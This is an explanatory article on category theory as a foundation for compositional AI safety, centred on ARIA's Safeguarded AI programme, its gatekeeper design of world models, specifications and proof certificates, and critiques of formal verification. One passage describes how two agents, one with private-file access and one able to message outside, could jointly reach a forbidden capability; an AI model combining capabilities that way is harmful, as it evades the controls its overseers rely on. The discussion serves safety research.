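# Category theory as a foundation for compositional AI safety

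## What is category theory, and what would make AI safety compositional?

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies composition, or how things of one kind combine to make more things of the same kind. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane founded it in the 1940s to compare different areas of pure mathematics. Researchers have since used it in computer science, physics and engineering, in work known as applied category theory. Some mathematicians and AI safety researchers now propose it as a basis for compositional safety. A method is compositional if it derives facts about a whole from facts about its parts and how they connect. The largest such effort is part of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

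Large systems can have too many possible conditions to check one by one. An AI system that runs a chemical plant forms a single system with the pumps and valves it controls and the people who work around them. Suppose an engineer describes the plant as ten parts, each with 100 possible conditions. Checking the parts separately means looking at 1,000 conditions, but checking the whole means looking at all 10^20 combinations, which would take a computer about 3,000 years at a billion per second. Because of this growth, Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, argue for dividing the problem. If each part meets its specification (a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable), and the specifications of the parts together imply that of the whole, nobody has to check the combinations.

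The introductory textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (Fong and Spivak, 2018) uses the example of a vehicle that must keep a safe distance from other objects. A sensor estimates the true distance, a controller reads the estimate and signals go or stop, and a motor moves the vehicle, which changes the true distance. Each part has its own guarantee, and the sensor's might be that its estimate is always within 5 cm of the true distance. If the vehicle must stay 2 m clear, the controller must then treat an estimate of 2.05 m as the limit, because the true distance may already be 2 m. This limit depends on both the sensor's guarantee and the required distance. Fong and Spivak use such reasoning only to establish what a system can do, not to predict what it will do. For example, a double pendulum's motion is chaotic, but its possible positions and velocities are completely understood.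 A safety proof only needs to show that none of the possibilities is unsafe.

### Categories, functors and string diagrams

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) informally defines a process as compositional if it relies only on some basic atoms and a strategy for combining them. The definition of a category makes this exact. A category is a collection of objects and of arrows between them, with a rule for chaining arrows. If f is an arrow from X to Y and g is an arrow from Y to Z, chaining them gives an arrow g∘f ("g after f") from X to Z. Every object must have an identity arrow, which changes nothing when chained with another arrow, and (h∘g)∘f must equal h∘(g∘f), so a chain of three needs no brackets. In a railway, for example, the objects are stations, the arrows are journeys, chaining is making one journey after another, and the identity at a station is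 staying put.

A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and the chaining of arrows, so that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). Distance is a functor on railway journeys. It maps each journey to a number, in a category with a single object where the arrows are numbers and chaining is addition. If A to B is 30 km and B to C is 20 km, the journey from A to C through B is 50 km. Ticket price is usually not a functor. If the two separate tickets cost £10 and £8, a through ticket may cost £15, and you cannot work that out from the two separate prices. Asking whether a quantity is a functor therefore means asking whether you can compute it piece by piece.

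The functor law can also constrain data. Fong and Spivak treat the layout of a database as a category and the data in it as a functor into sets and functions. One of their layouts has a single column and a rule that following it twice gives the same result as following it once. A table that sends each US citizen to the president satisfies this rule, since the president's president is the president. No functor corresponds to a table that sends each person to their mother, because their mother's mother is a different person.

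In a monoidal category, one can also place objects and arrows side by side. In a kitchen, the objects are collections of ingredients and the arrows are recipes, and one cook can make dough while another makes sauce. Placing arrows side by side must be compatible with chaining them, so describing the work round by round gives the same meal as describing it cook by cook. In a numerical example, the left track adds 1 and then squares, while the right track doubles and then subtracts 3. Starting from the pair (3, 4), the first round gives (4, 8) and the second gives (16, 5). Following each track separately gives 3 → 4 → 16 and 4 → 8 → 5, which is the same result.

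A string diagram is a picture of boxes and wires that denotes an arrow in a monoidal category. Boxes joined by a wire stand for chained arrows, and boxes side by side with no wire between them stand for arrows in parallel. String diagrams show some distinctions that ordinary algebraic notation does not. For example, someone who needs two completed copies of a form can photocopy the blank and fill it in twice, or fill it in once and photocopy the result. If x is the blank form and g is the step of filling it in, algebra writes both as g(x), g(x), but their string diagrams differ, as Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) point out in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*. The difference matters when g takes a lot of computation.

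They also stress that a string diagram is an expression in a formal grammar as well as a drawing, so one can prove things about all diagrams by induction, which helps with verification. The proof shows that each basic box has a property, and that chaining boxes and placing them side by side preserve it. Suppose no box in a water-treatment diagram puts out more water than it takes in. Chaining two such boxes or running them in parallel preserves this, so no diagram built in these two ways, however large, puts out more water than it takes in. Compositional checking works well here, but much of the difficulty in safety is that the properties people care about are not preserved in this way when parts are combined.

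### Lenses

The arrows above carry things in one direction. A controller needs traffic both ways, with observations coming out of the plant and actions going in. The part of a system through which it affects and is affected by others is its interface, and in the simplest case an interface is a pair: a set O of observations and a set A of actions. A lens from the interface (O₁, A₁) to the interface (O₂, A₂) is a pair of maps:

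w: O₁ → O₂

w#: O₁ × A₂ → A₁

The forward map w passes observations outward. The backward map w# takes the original observation, together with an action chosen on the far side, and returns an action for the near side. If a second lens, with maps t and t#, runs from (O₂, A₂) to (O₃, A₃), the two chain as follows:

(t∘w)(o₁) = t(w(o₁))

(t∘w)#(o₁, a₃) = w#(o₁, t#(w(o₁), a₃))

The observation goes out through w and then t. The action comes back first through t#, which also takes the middle interface's observation w(o₁) as input, and then through w#.

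The formulas can be applied to a heated tank whose thermometer reads in tenths of a degree. The first lens rounds the reading to whole degrees on the way out, and on the way back it turns a target temperature into a change in tenths: w#(o₁, a₂) = 10a₂ − o₁. The second lens shows an operator how far the tank is above 20 degrees, t(o₂) = o₂ − 20, and turns the request "cool by a₃ degrees" into a target, t#(o₂, a₃) = o₂ − a₃. If the thermometer reads 253, or 25.3 degrees, the first lens passes on 25 and the operator sees 5. When the operator asks for 2 degrees of cooling, the target becomes 25 − 2 = 23, and the instruction to the tank becomes 230 − 253 = −23. The tank cools by 2.3 degrees instead of 2 because the first lens rounded 25.3 down to 25.

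Interfaces and lenses form a category, which is monoidal because two lenses can run in parallel. Capucci and Myers also write the wiring between machines, meaning which output feeds which input, as a lens, so joining machines becomes chaining arrows. There is some evidence that wiring is worth describing separately. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that when language models deliberate in sequence, changing only their order can dramatically change the outcome, and early judgments spread whether they are right or wrong.

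### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Fong and Spivak begin their book with about the smallest case in which checking the parts gives the wrong answer about the whole. Take three points a, b and c, which might be sites on a power grid or people who could infect one another. A system is a choice of which points are linked, and if a is linked to b and b to c, then a is linked to c. Three points allow five systems. An observer, Alice, checks only whether a system links a to c, which two of the five do.

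Suppose Alice checks whether a is linked to c. System 1 links only a to b, and System 2 links only b to c, so her answer is no for each. Joining the systems means pooling their links and adding any that follow from them, so the joined system links all three points and her answer becomes yes. If a is an infected person and c a vulnerable one, two local authorities can each correctly report finding no route from a to c, even though one exists.

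A better rule for combining the two answers would not help. If we join two systems that have no links at all, Alice again answers no for each, but this time the correct answer for the joined system is also no. Any rule that receives "no, no" in both cases must return the same verdict, which will be wrong in one of them. The information was lost when Alice observed the systems, before the answers were combined. *On the Mathematical Structure of Cascade Effects and Emergent Phenomena* (2019) likewise argues that such effects emerge only once someone conceals features of a system by declaring what counts as observable.

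The remedy is to record more at the interface. If Alice's report lists every linked pair, it reads {ab} for system 1 and {bc} for system 2. Pooling the lists and adding the implied pair gives {ab, bc, ac}, which is correct, and the same method works for any two systems. The report doesn't have to contain every link. Suppose each authority watches 1,000 people and only b appears in both groups. Every route from a in the first group to c in the second passes through b, so the reports need only record whether a links to b in the first group and whether b links to c in the second. The hope for compositional safety rests on this kind of saving, which shrinks as the overlap grows. With 500 people in common, the reports must cover the links among all 500. *Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) pursues the remedy in general form. It extracts from each system a mathematical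 object that encodes the system's potential to generate new phenomena on interaction, and uses those objects to relate the properties of the whole to the separate systems.

Software engineers have long known this problem as feature interaction, in which components that pass their own tests misbehave together, as *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recounts. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes it for AI agents. One agent holds a capability u₁ and another holds u₂, and together these yield a forbidden capability that neither agent can reach alone. For example, one agent may have access to private files while the other can send messages outside. Spera, who works at a company and has a provisional patent on the method, found joint dependencies in 42.6% of multi-tool runs from public benchmarks. That figure includes dependencies of every kind, so it shows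 that the structure is common but not how often the result is dangerous. Spera also claims that the failure cannot occur where all links are pairwise. This is true if both agents share one fixed set of links and differ only in what they start with. The a-b-c example has only pairwise links and still fails, because each system brings its own links. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known in logic and security.

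In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a harsher result, that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent coupling a language model to a general-purpose computer will run a dangerous program. For example, an agent might run some harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting what such agents will do requires solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program finishes, and no algorithm can do that. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, and no efficient general method is known for PSPACE-complete problems. They too conclude that agents proven safe individually can be unsafe in a group.

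In these cases the bare verdict "safe" fails to combine, and it carries as little information as Alice's yes or no. The theorems of Franco and Gershenson cover all possible agents, so they do not rule out checking a particular system whose parts interact through narrow, well-described interfaces. It is harder to say whether a part that contains a large AI model can have such an interface. An agent that can write and run any program shares a great deal with its surroundings, so it is closer to the case of 500 people in common than to the case of one.

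### Compositionality theorems

Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, use the name compositionality theorem for a method of deriving facts about a composite system from facts about its components and the process that connects them. In categorical terms such a theorem is a structure-preserving map from systems to their behaviours. Write B(s) for the recorded behaviour of a system s, and w for a way of wiring two systems together. The theorem then says that

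B(w(s₁, s₂)) = B(w)(B(s₁), B(s₂)).

The left side of the equation joins the systems and then observes the result, while the right side observes each system and then combines the records using an operation B(w) that depends only on the wiring. This is the functor equation again, with two inputs. When B lists the linked pairs, both sides equal {ab, bc, ac}. When B gives only the answer to Alice's question, the left side is "yes", and no choice of B(w) makes the two sides agree in every case.

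Such exact theorems are not always available. Libkind and Myers warn that we can often derive only some of a system's behaviours from those of its parts, and must then study the difference between the derived behaviours and the actual ones. Category theorists call a map lax if it preserves composition in only one direction, and strong if it preserves composition fully. According to *Obstructions to Compositionality* (2023), the gap between lax and strong maps separates what divide and conquer can compute from what it cannot.

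The direction of a lax map matters for safety. If "no" ranks below "yes", combining Alice's two answers with "or" never gives an answer that ranks above the one for the joined system, because if either part links a to c, the whole does too. An inspector can therefore raise an alarm if the combined answer is "yes". An all-clear requires a bound in the other direction, meaning a record that includes everything the joined system can do, even if it also includes some things it cannot.

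### Working tool or organizing language

The a-b-c example didn't require category theory, because a programmer who had never heard of a functor would list the linked pairs and merge them. Category theorists add the diagnosis that Alice's question preserves the ordering of systems (more links never turn a yes into a no) but not their joining. They also add a vocabulary for stating the same diagnosis about power grids, epidemics and software. Here category theory serves as an organizing language, a notation that states known results uniformly without making new ones easier to reach. A working tool yields a result, a computation or a guarantee that was unavailable or harder to obtain without it.

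Three tests help to tell them apart. The first is whether the theory has produced a result that people could not otherwise get, or could get only with more effort or money. The second is whether any software depends on the theory, so that removing the theory would change what the program can do; it is not enough that category theorists wrote the program. The third is whether people who are not category theorists use it, since enthusiasm within the field is weak evidence of value outside it.

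Piedeleu and Zanasi cite the ZX-calculus, a language of string diagrams for quantum computing, as a success of the categorical approach. It underlies state-of-the-art algorithms for optimising quantum circuits, and quantum computing companies are adopting it widely. Some applied category theorists also judge their own work by its practical use. *Algorithmic and Extremal Obstructions Through the Language of Cohomology* (2024) concedes that a reader could fairly think that detecting failures of compositionality is satisfying but of little practical use without general methods for fixing them.

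## Why did a UK funding agency bet on category theory, and how has the bet changed?

In May 2021, category theorists and AI safety researchers met online over three weeks to find out what their fields could offer each other. The summit, called Finding the Right Abstractions, grew out of exchanges between the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. Other safety researchers came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Pactum AI, a company that automates contract negotiations. The category theorists came from Topos and four universities, including Oxford and Stanford.

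According to Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, the safety researchers at the summit wanted to know how to control the existential risk from AI, how people could keep their present degree of control over their surroundings, and when statistical data alone can prove causation, while the category theorists asked what intelligence is, what control is and what makes something alive. The organisers thought that notions such as agency and control still lacked good mathematical definitions, and that category theory might supply them.

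Hirsh, a category theorist who acted as the summit's recorder, noticed that when a safety researcher posed a problem, someone, often a category theorist, would question its central concept. When one person spoke of controlling AI, another asked whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh sympathized philosophically with the category theorists, but in most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard them make no explicit attempt to move from questioning concepts to providing tools. He thought the lectures hinted at a way to do so. Mathematicians had escaped Russell's paradox, for example, by giving up the assumption that every description defines a set and adding rules for building new sets from old ones. Category theorists might similarly replace sweeping assumptions about truth or control with structures that do the same job.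 He suggested another summit to test whether any of the abstractions could do that job.

One speaker, St Clere Smithe, had the more practical aim of finding a common language for combining models. His *Compositional Active Inference* (2021) described this search and his dissatisfaction with the mathematics of computational neuroscience. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad who had recorded an introductory conversation for the summit, wanted the same thing on a much larger scale. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling*, davidad and Lynch (2023) proposed using category theory to build tools for understanding systems of global scope. Such systems cross disciplines, and researchers often cannot solve a problem in one discipline with its usual mathematics and software.

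By early 2024 Dalrymple was a programme director at ARIA, which looks for areas that few others explore and that would be important if the ideas behind them proved true. ARIA also lets its directors change course before they have complete information, so one director's conviction could become a national programme.

### From world model to gatekeeper

In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that testing alone will not be reliable enough to certify powerful AI systems, because they may exploit situations that nobody has experienced. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple (2024) applied this argument to two common methods. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model and estimate how often it answers unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Both methods can uncover a danger,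 but finding none gives little assurance about the questions nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition of the system's environment.

His design begins with a world model, an explicit mathematical model of the setting in which the AI will act. AI models of roughly human ability help draft it from scientific papers, data and conversations with experts, and people audit every change the way programmers review code. For a heated tank in a chemical plant, the world model would describe how the temperature responds to the heater and the surroundings, and how likely disturbances are.

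The next step is to write the specification. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have a probability below 10⁻⁴ of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the tank, the harm is overheating. Suppose the tank would overheat 100 times in 10,000 days if the AI did nothing. With the AI it overheats only 12 times, but on two of those days it would have stayed cool without the AI. The specification allows fewer than one such day in 10,000, so this controller fails, although it prevents most of the accidents. People who care more about the total number of accidents would write a different specification, so Dalrymple included research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable risks.

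Developers then train the controller, a neural network that will run the tank, to perform well and to be easy to verify. If the verifier finds a situation in which the specification fails, they can add that situation to the training examples.

Meanwhile, another AI model searches for a certificate. Suppose the retrained controller makes each minute's temperature half the previous one plus 10 degrees, plus a disturbance of at most 1 degree either way, and the tank is unsafe at 30 degrees. The interval from 16 to 24 degrees can serve as a certificate. From 24, the highest possible next temperature is 12 + 10 + 1 = 23, and from 16 the lowest is 8 + 10 − 1 = 17, so a tank that starts inside the interval never leaves it or reaches 30. Finding such an interval for a complicated system may take a long search, but checking this one takes only the two calculations above. If, according to the world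 model, the chance of a larger disturbance on a given day is at most 3 in 100,000, the controller meets the specification.

A small proof checker, which people have verified separately, examines the certificate, and the AI system goes into operation only if the certificate passes. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. People have to trust the world model, the specification and the checker, but not the AI model that found the proof.

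He also proposed checks while the system runs. Before each action, a verifier confirms that a simple backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The check before the previous action guarantees that the backup can still return the system to safety.

Dalrymple hoped this would eventually change the politics of AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, competing countries and companies could agree to use advanced AI only with such guarantees, provided the method was ready in under 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

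### The case for category theory and the comparison with databases

Dalrymple argues for using category theory in settings that cross scientific fields, though a single tank does not need it. A lockdown changes the demand on a power grid, and a vaccine programme changes the course of an epidemic, so a model of the grid alone leaves out some of the ways an AI system could cause harm. Epidemiologists, grid engineers and research planners use different kinds of mathematics, with different assumptions about time, chance and what counts as a state.

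Dalrymple wanted what he called a meta-ontology, a framework in which people can state many different kinds of model and join them. He rejected the idea of a single language that lists every kind of thing in the world and every relation between them, citing the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that the world's complexity is endless and that developers should build in only general methods for capturing it. Instead, he was looking for a common generalisation of differential equations and many other such frameworks. Category theory was a natural candidate because it describes how things join separately from what the things are. Libkind and Myers, for example, have since developed their double operadic theory of systems along these lines.

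ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) compares the hoped-for language with the algebra of relations behind modern database theory. Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, introduced this algebra in 1970. He described data as tables and queries as a few operations that take tables in and give tables out, so one operation can always follow another. The operations also obey laws that software can use to save work. Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers and 100,000 orders, and someone wants the orders from its ten customers in Leeds. Matching every customer with every order and then picking out Leeds takes 100 million comparisons. Picking out the ten customers first takes about one million. Codd's algebra guarantees that both methods give the same answer, so the database can choose the faster one automatically.

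Codd's relational model is a good example of mathematics becoming a working tool. To match it, a categorical modelling language would need laws that let software rearrange or simplify a joined model without changing its meaning, and the savings would have to be large enough for people to notice. It would also need time. The first commercial database to use SQL, the query language that grew out of Codd's model, appeared in 1979, nine years after his paper, whereas the ARIA programme runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

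The comparison comes from a workshop that ARIA held in Birmingham in March 2024 to find research problems that one or a few students could take on within 3 to 24 months. One group discussed uncertainty. Mathematicians already had good ways to chain steps whose outcomes are random and, separately, steps whose outcomes are merely unknown, and researchers around the programme had recently identified a method that handles both. The group asked whether this method could also work with a technique for updating probabilities on evidence. Another group looked for a mathematical setting for expressing imprecise probabilities of reaching a given state. Others worked on systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, on logics for statements about time and chance, and on how machine learning should connect to world models and specifications.

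The remaining proposal treats proofs as arrows. It describes a system by all the histories it can produce, and a specification by all the histories it allows. The system meets the specification if there is a map that sends each of its histories to an allowed one without changing what an observer at the interface would see. For example, if a specification for the tank forbids two hot hours in a row, then over two hours it allows cool–cool, cool–hot and hot–cool. A system that can produce only cool–cool and cool–hot has such a map, which sends each history to the same history in the specification. If the system can also produce hot–hot, there is no map, because no allowed history looks the same to the observer. Over two hours, the map is just a list of which history goes to which. The hope is that the general rules for joining arrows will then also join proofs.

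By the end, ARIA saw an emerging consensus that systems and specifications should form two separate double categories. A double category has two kinds of arrows, here one for joining systems and the other for comparing them. The agreement is weak evidence that this is the best approach, because ARIA had deliberately centred the invitation list on applied category theory, though it also invited people with links to formal verification, AI safety and machine learning.

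### The money and the 22 theory projects

ARIA backed Safeguarded AI with £59m and divided it into tooling, machine learning and applications. Tooling covers the theory, the software platform, the user interface and the social questions of who decides on specifications. The agency offered a total of £14.2m for the platform and interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*, and would decide after twelve months whether to continue.

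ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to lead to one "dissertation-length definition" of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. The table below groups the projects by subject, based mainly on their titles.

| Group | Projects and their leads |
|---|---|
| Categorical (9) | String diagrams for probabilistic processes (Zanasi); philosophy of applied category theory (Corfield); double categorical systems theory (Myers); monoidal coalgebraic metrics (Bonchi); double categorical theory of specification languages (Capucci); categorical programming (Master and Mihejevs); categorical probability (Staton); string-diagrammatic probabilistic logic (Sobocinski); profunctors, a categorical generalisation of relations (Gambino) |
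| Borderline (3) | Core representation for the programme (Kammar); Petri nets, which model processes that share resources (Hadzihasanovic); event structures (Kavvos) |
| Not categorical (10) | Certification of AI agents (Abate); stochastic modelling and verification (Calinescu); quantitative logic for verified machine learning (Komendantskaya and Atkey); learning-theoretic AI safety (Kosoy); protocols for distributed processes (Yoshida); randomised distributed systems (Silva); supermartingale certificates (Giacobbe); tensor contraction for verifying neural networks (Gogioso); computational mechanics (Rosas); modal types for probabilistic programs (Rajani and Orchard) |

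The three borderline projects are hard to classify because researchers study their subjects both with and without category theory. Even if all three count as categorical, ten of the 22 projects do not depend on the theory. ARIA bet more on category theory than any other funder of AI safety has, but it hedged. Several of the non-categorical projects work directly on certificates, which the gatekeeper needs whether or not anyone uses category theory to combine models.

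### How the programme changed

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part first. It had planned to give a single non-profit organisation £18m to adapt AI models for writing world models, finding proofs and training verifiable controllers. It offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, and set a deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said the agency had stopped the selection because every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would arrive anyway, and had already told colleagues that they would more likely than not choose no team.

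The £18m went to tooling, including the theory, so the pivot put more money into the part of the programme that contains most of the category theory. But Dalrymple's reasoning could also weaken the case for that part. If general-purpose models soon become good at formal modelling in existing languages, a new language has to offer more to be worth learning. His answer was to extend the toolkit to software, hardware and groups of AI agents, and to release it openly so that AI companies can train their models on it.

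ARIA then changed the applications. In April 2025, nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in critical settings, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. These projects will run to their scheduled end, but ARIA announces on its *Safeguarded AI* overview page that there will be no second phase for physical systems and that cybersecurity comes first. The first phase rested partly on the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly, in which case a safer way of deploying it could become the norm. ARIA now regards that hypothesis as false.

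Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, became its director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann also concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient to AI. The programme still bets on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Ammann argues that circuits, program structures, Petri nets and string diagrams are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one foundation can host them all. This is true, but it supports using category theory as an organizing language. The promise of a working tool rests on the library of composability results that the thesis also plans, and on the comparison with Codd, which Ammann keeps, though the expected users are now AI agents instead of people.

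Category theory has a more modest place elsewhere in the thesis. Ammann lists it as one of five strands of earlier work for the software platform to build on, along with distributed databases, version control, proof assistants and compiler design. The main idea in the plans for checking neural controllers is to have AI train a certificate that a small program can then check, an approach that came from control theory and verification.

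ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for cybersecurity proposals, followed on 20 May. ARIA sought three to six teams to build production-grade software with machine-checked proofs of its key security properties. It later chose eight projects and raised the sum to £22m, as ARIA's *Insights* page reports. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Later in 2026 ARIA moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, and it still accepts cybersecurity proposals.

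The categorical projects have fared fairly well through these changes. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed. Two of them are categorical, four are not, and the other is Kammar's. At least five categorical projects remain active, including those of Myers, Capucci and Staton.

### A proof about the model is not a proof about the world

Safeguarded AI started from the belief that people will eventually build auditable models that, in Dalrymple's words, "comprehensively capture" the physical phenomena and social possibilities on which human flourishing depends. Critics doubt this, and add that a proof applies only to the model. For example, the tank's certificate is correct as long as disturbances stay within 1 degree. If someone leaves a steam valve open and adds 8 degrees, a tank at 24 goes to 12 + 10 + 8 = 30, which is unsafe even though the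 proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Ammann and others addressed this in the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define the approach by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that provides an auditable certificate, and they state that the guarantee is relative to the world model. They rank world models from none at all to models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics. Their most useful point is that a model can be cautious without being detailed. An engineer who is unsure about the tank can allow for disturbances of up to 4.5 degrees and use the interval from 11 to 29. From 29 the highest next temperature is 14.5 + 10 + 4.5 = 29, and from 11 the lowest is 5.5 + 10 − 4.5 = 11, so the tank is still safe. The drawback is that the engineer may have to reject controllers that would in fact have been safe.

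This kind of caution helps more with quantities whose size is uncertain than with things the modellers left out altogether, and joining models can make such omissions more likely. If each of ten component models has an independent 1% chance of omitting something important, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A proof that harm has a probability below 10⁻⁴ within the joined model is then a poor guide to the real risk.

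Checks during operation can catch some omissions. If the tank is at 20 degrees and the model allows at most 21 a minute later, a reading of 26 shows that the model is wrong, and the backup controller can take over. This works only if the sensors detect the error before harm occurs and the backup does not depend on the part of the model that was wrong.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is a more thorough critique. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for the physical world we can hope at best for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He says the threats that worry people most involve biology and human behaviour, which are too complex to model precisely or measure in enough detail. He also points out that a certificate is not enough on its own, because someone has to inspect the actual machine to check that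 it matches the one in the proof. Ammann accepts a version of this last point, and lists as an unsolved problem how a party who did not produce a proof can know that it applies to the system in front of them.

Dickson's objection is strong against the hope of comprehensive models and against any plan to prove that no AI anywhere will cause a catastrophe. It is weaker against the applications Dalrymple recommended as early tests. He asked for areas that scientists already understand in principle, where they can take the necessary measurements and where small errors in the starting conditions do not swamp the predictions. Engineers already rely on models in such areas, and a checked proof removes one source of error, though not the others.

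Software is the most favourable case, because the code that engineers verify is close to the code that runs. But ARIA concedes that even there a specification may be incomplete and the model of the attacker may leave out real routes of attack. It therefore wanted an independent red team to spend one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break what the other teams had proved. ARIA also limits its claim to attacks that work purely by sending data to code, which excludes tricking employees or tampering with suppliers. It estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

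### Is composing models the bottleneck?

Dalrymple focused on world models because he doubted the alternatives. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of his earlier plan, he assumed that training language models on human feedback would not be enough to align them, that reverse-engineering an arbitrary model to see how it works would not be feasible, and that building an understandable world model step by step would be easier. People who share these assumptions need world models that cover everything an AI system could affect. Such models have to be joined from parts, because separate models can miss a danger that arises only between them, as with the three linked points. Joining world models matters much less to people who expect better training or better inspection of AI models to be enough.

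Other obstacles could stop the programme first, including the labour that proofs require. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, a small operating-system core, or one to two lines per person per working day. ARIA expects AI to remove much of this labour, and cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language and 27% in another. As proofs take less work, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to write and audit. Better ways of joining models would not determine what to specify. They could usefully make the joined assumptions easier to inspect, but Ammann assigns that problem mainly to research on how people and AI work together.

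Adoption is another obstacle. An AI company can release a general-purpose model without any world model, and ARIA left its first plan because risky models are becoming openly available. A gatekeeper around one power grid does not restrain a model that somebody else runs. Ammann also acknowledges that AI's help with proofs still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, so the programme relies partly on the kinds of alignment research that Dalrymple had doubted.

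The turn to cybersecurity also makes the bet on category theory harder to judge. Researchers have already verified seL4 and the compiler CompCert using proof assistants without category theory, so eight successful security projects would be good evidence for AI-assisted proofs but would not show whether category theory helps join models. A project that joined, for example, an epidemic model to a power grid model and proved something about both would be a much better test. Ammann still wants to reach physical systems and scientific modelling, and has not decided whether ARIA will make another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

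## How are models of separate systems joined into one?

Before modellers can join an epidemic model to a power grid model, they must decide what counts as a model of a system and what it means to join two of them. These answers differ from field to field, and the Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021) gives this variety as its reason for using mathematics as general as category theory.

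In their double operadic theory of systems, Libkind and Myers do not choose among these answers. They ask six questions instead, and they call any set of answers that fits together a systems theory:

1. What is a system?
2. What is the interface of a system?
3. Through what interactions can interfaces be connected?
4. What composite system results when systems are joined through an interaction?
5. What is a map between systems, or what does it mean for one system to simplify, simulate or contain another?
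6. When do maps between the parts combine into a map between the wholes?

Questions 1 to 4 are about joining systems, and questions 5 and 6 are about comparing them.

### Two tanks in a row

A Moore machine is one answer to question 1. It has a set of states S, a view function v that reads an output from the state, and an update function u that takes the state and an input and returns the next state. Its interface is the pair (O, A) of possible outputs and possible inputs. Suppose that every hour a tank passes on half of its water, keeps the other half and receives a litres from outside. If s is its content in litres, then

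v(s) = s/2

u(s, a) = s/2 + a

These two functions form a lens from (S, S) to (O, A), with the view as its forward map and the update as its backward map.

Now take two such tanks. Placed side by side without any connection, they form one machine with state (s₁, s₂), two outflows and two inflows. To connect them, we need a second lens, the wiring, which sends the outside inflow a to tank 1 and the outflow of tank 1 to tank 2:

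w(o₁, o₂) = (o₁, o₂)

w#((o₁, o₂), a) = (a, o₁)

Capucci and Myers call this kind of wiring a cascade. Chaining the two lenses gives the joined machine. The view reads the outflows s₁/2 and s₂/2, the wiring turns them and a into the pair of inflows (a, s₁/2), and the tanks update with those inflows:

s₁′ = s₁/2 + a

s₂′ = s₂/2 + s₁/2

If both tanks start empty and 2 litres arrive every hour, the joined machine runs as follows.

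| Hour | Content of tank 1 | Tank 1 passes on in the next hour | Content of tank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 1.875 | 2.75 |

Both tanks approach 4 litres, the level at which each loses 2 litres an hour and gains 2.

An engineer could have written the two equations without lenses, but lenses describe the tank separately from its connections, so either description can change without the other. For example, we can pump a single tank's outflow back in along with the fresh water, using the wiring w#(o, a) = a + o. The update becomes s/2 + a + s/2 = s + a, and the content grows without limit as 2, 4, 6, 8, .... The same tank settles under any constant inflow on its own, but it never settles in this loop.

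One can draw a lens that only copies, drops or reorders values as a wiring diagram, with the parts as boxes inside a larger box and wires between them. The larger box can then be a part in another diagram. The cascade is a wiring diagram, but the loop is not quite one because it also adds two numbers. Libkind and Myers treat this difference as important. In their general setting, an interaction can contain hidden machinery, even whole extra components, so they also give a way to restrict interactions to plain wiring.

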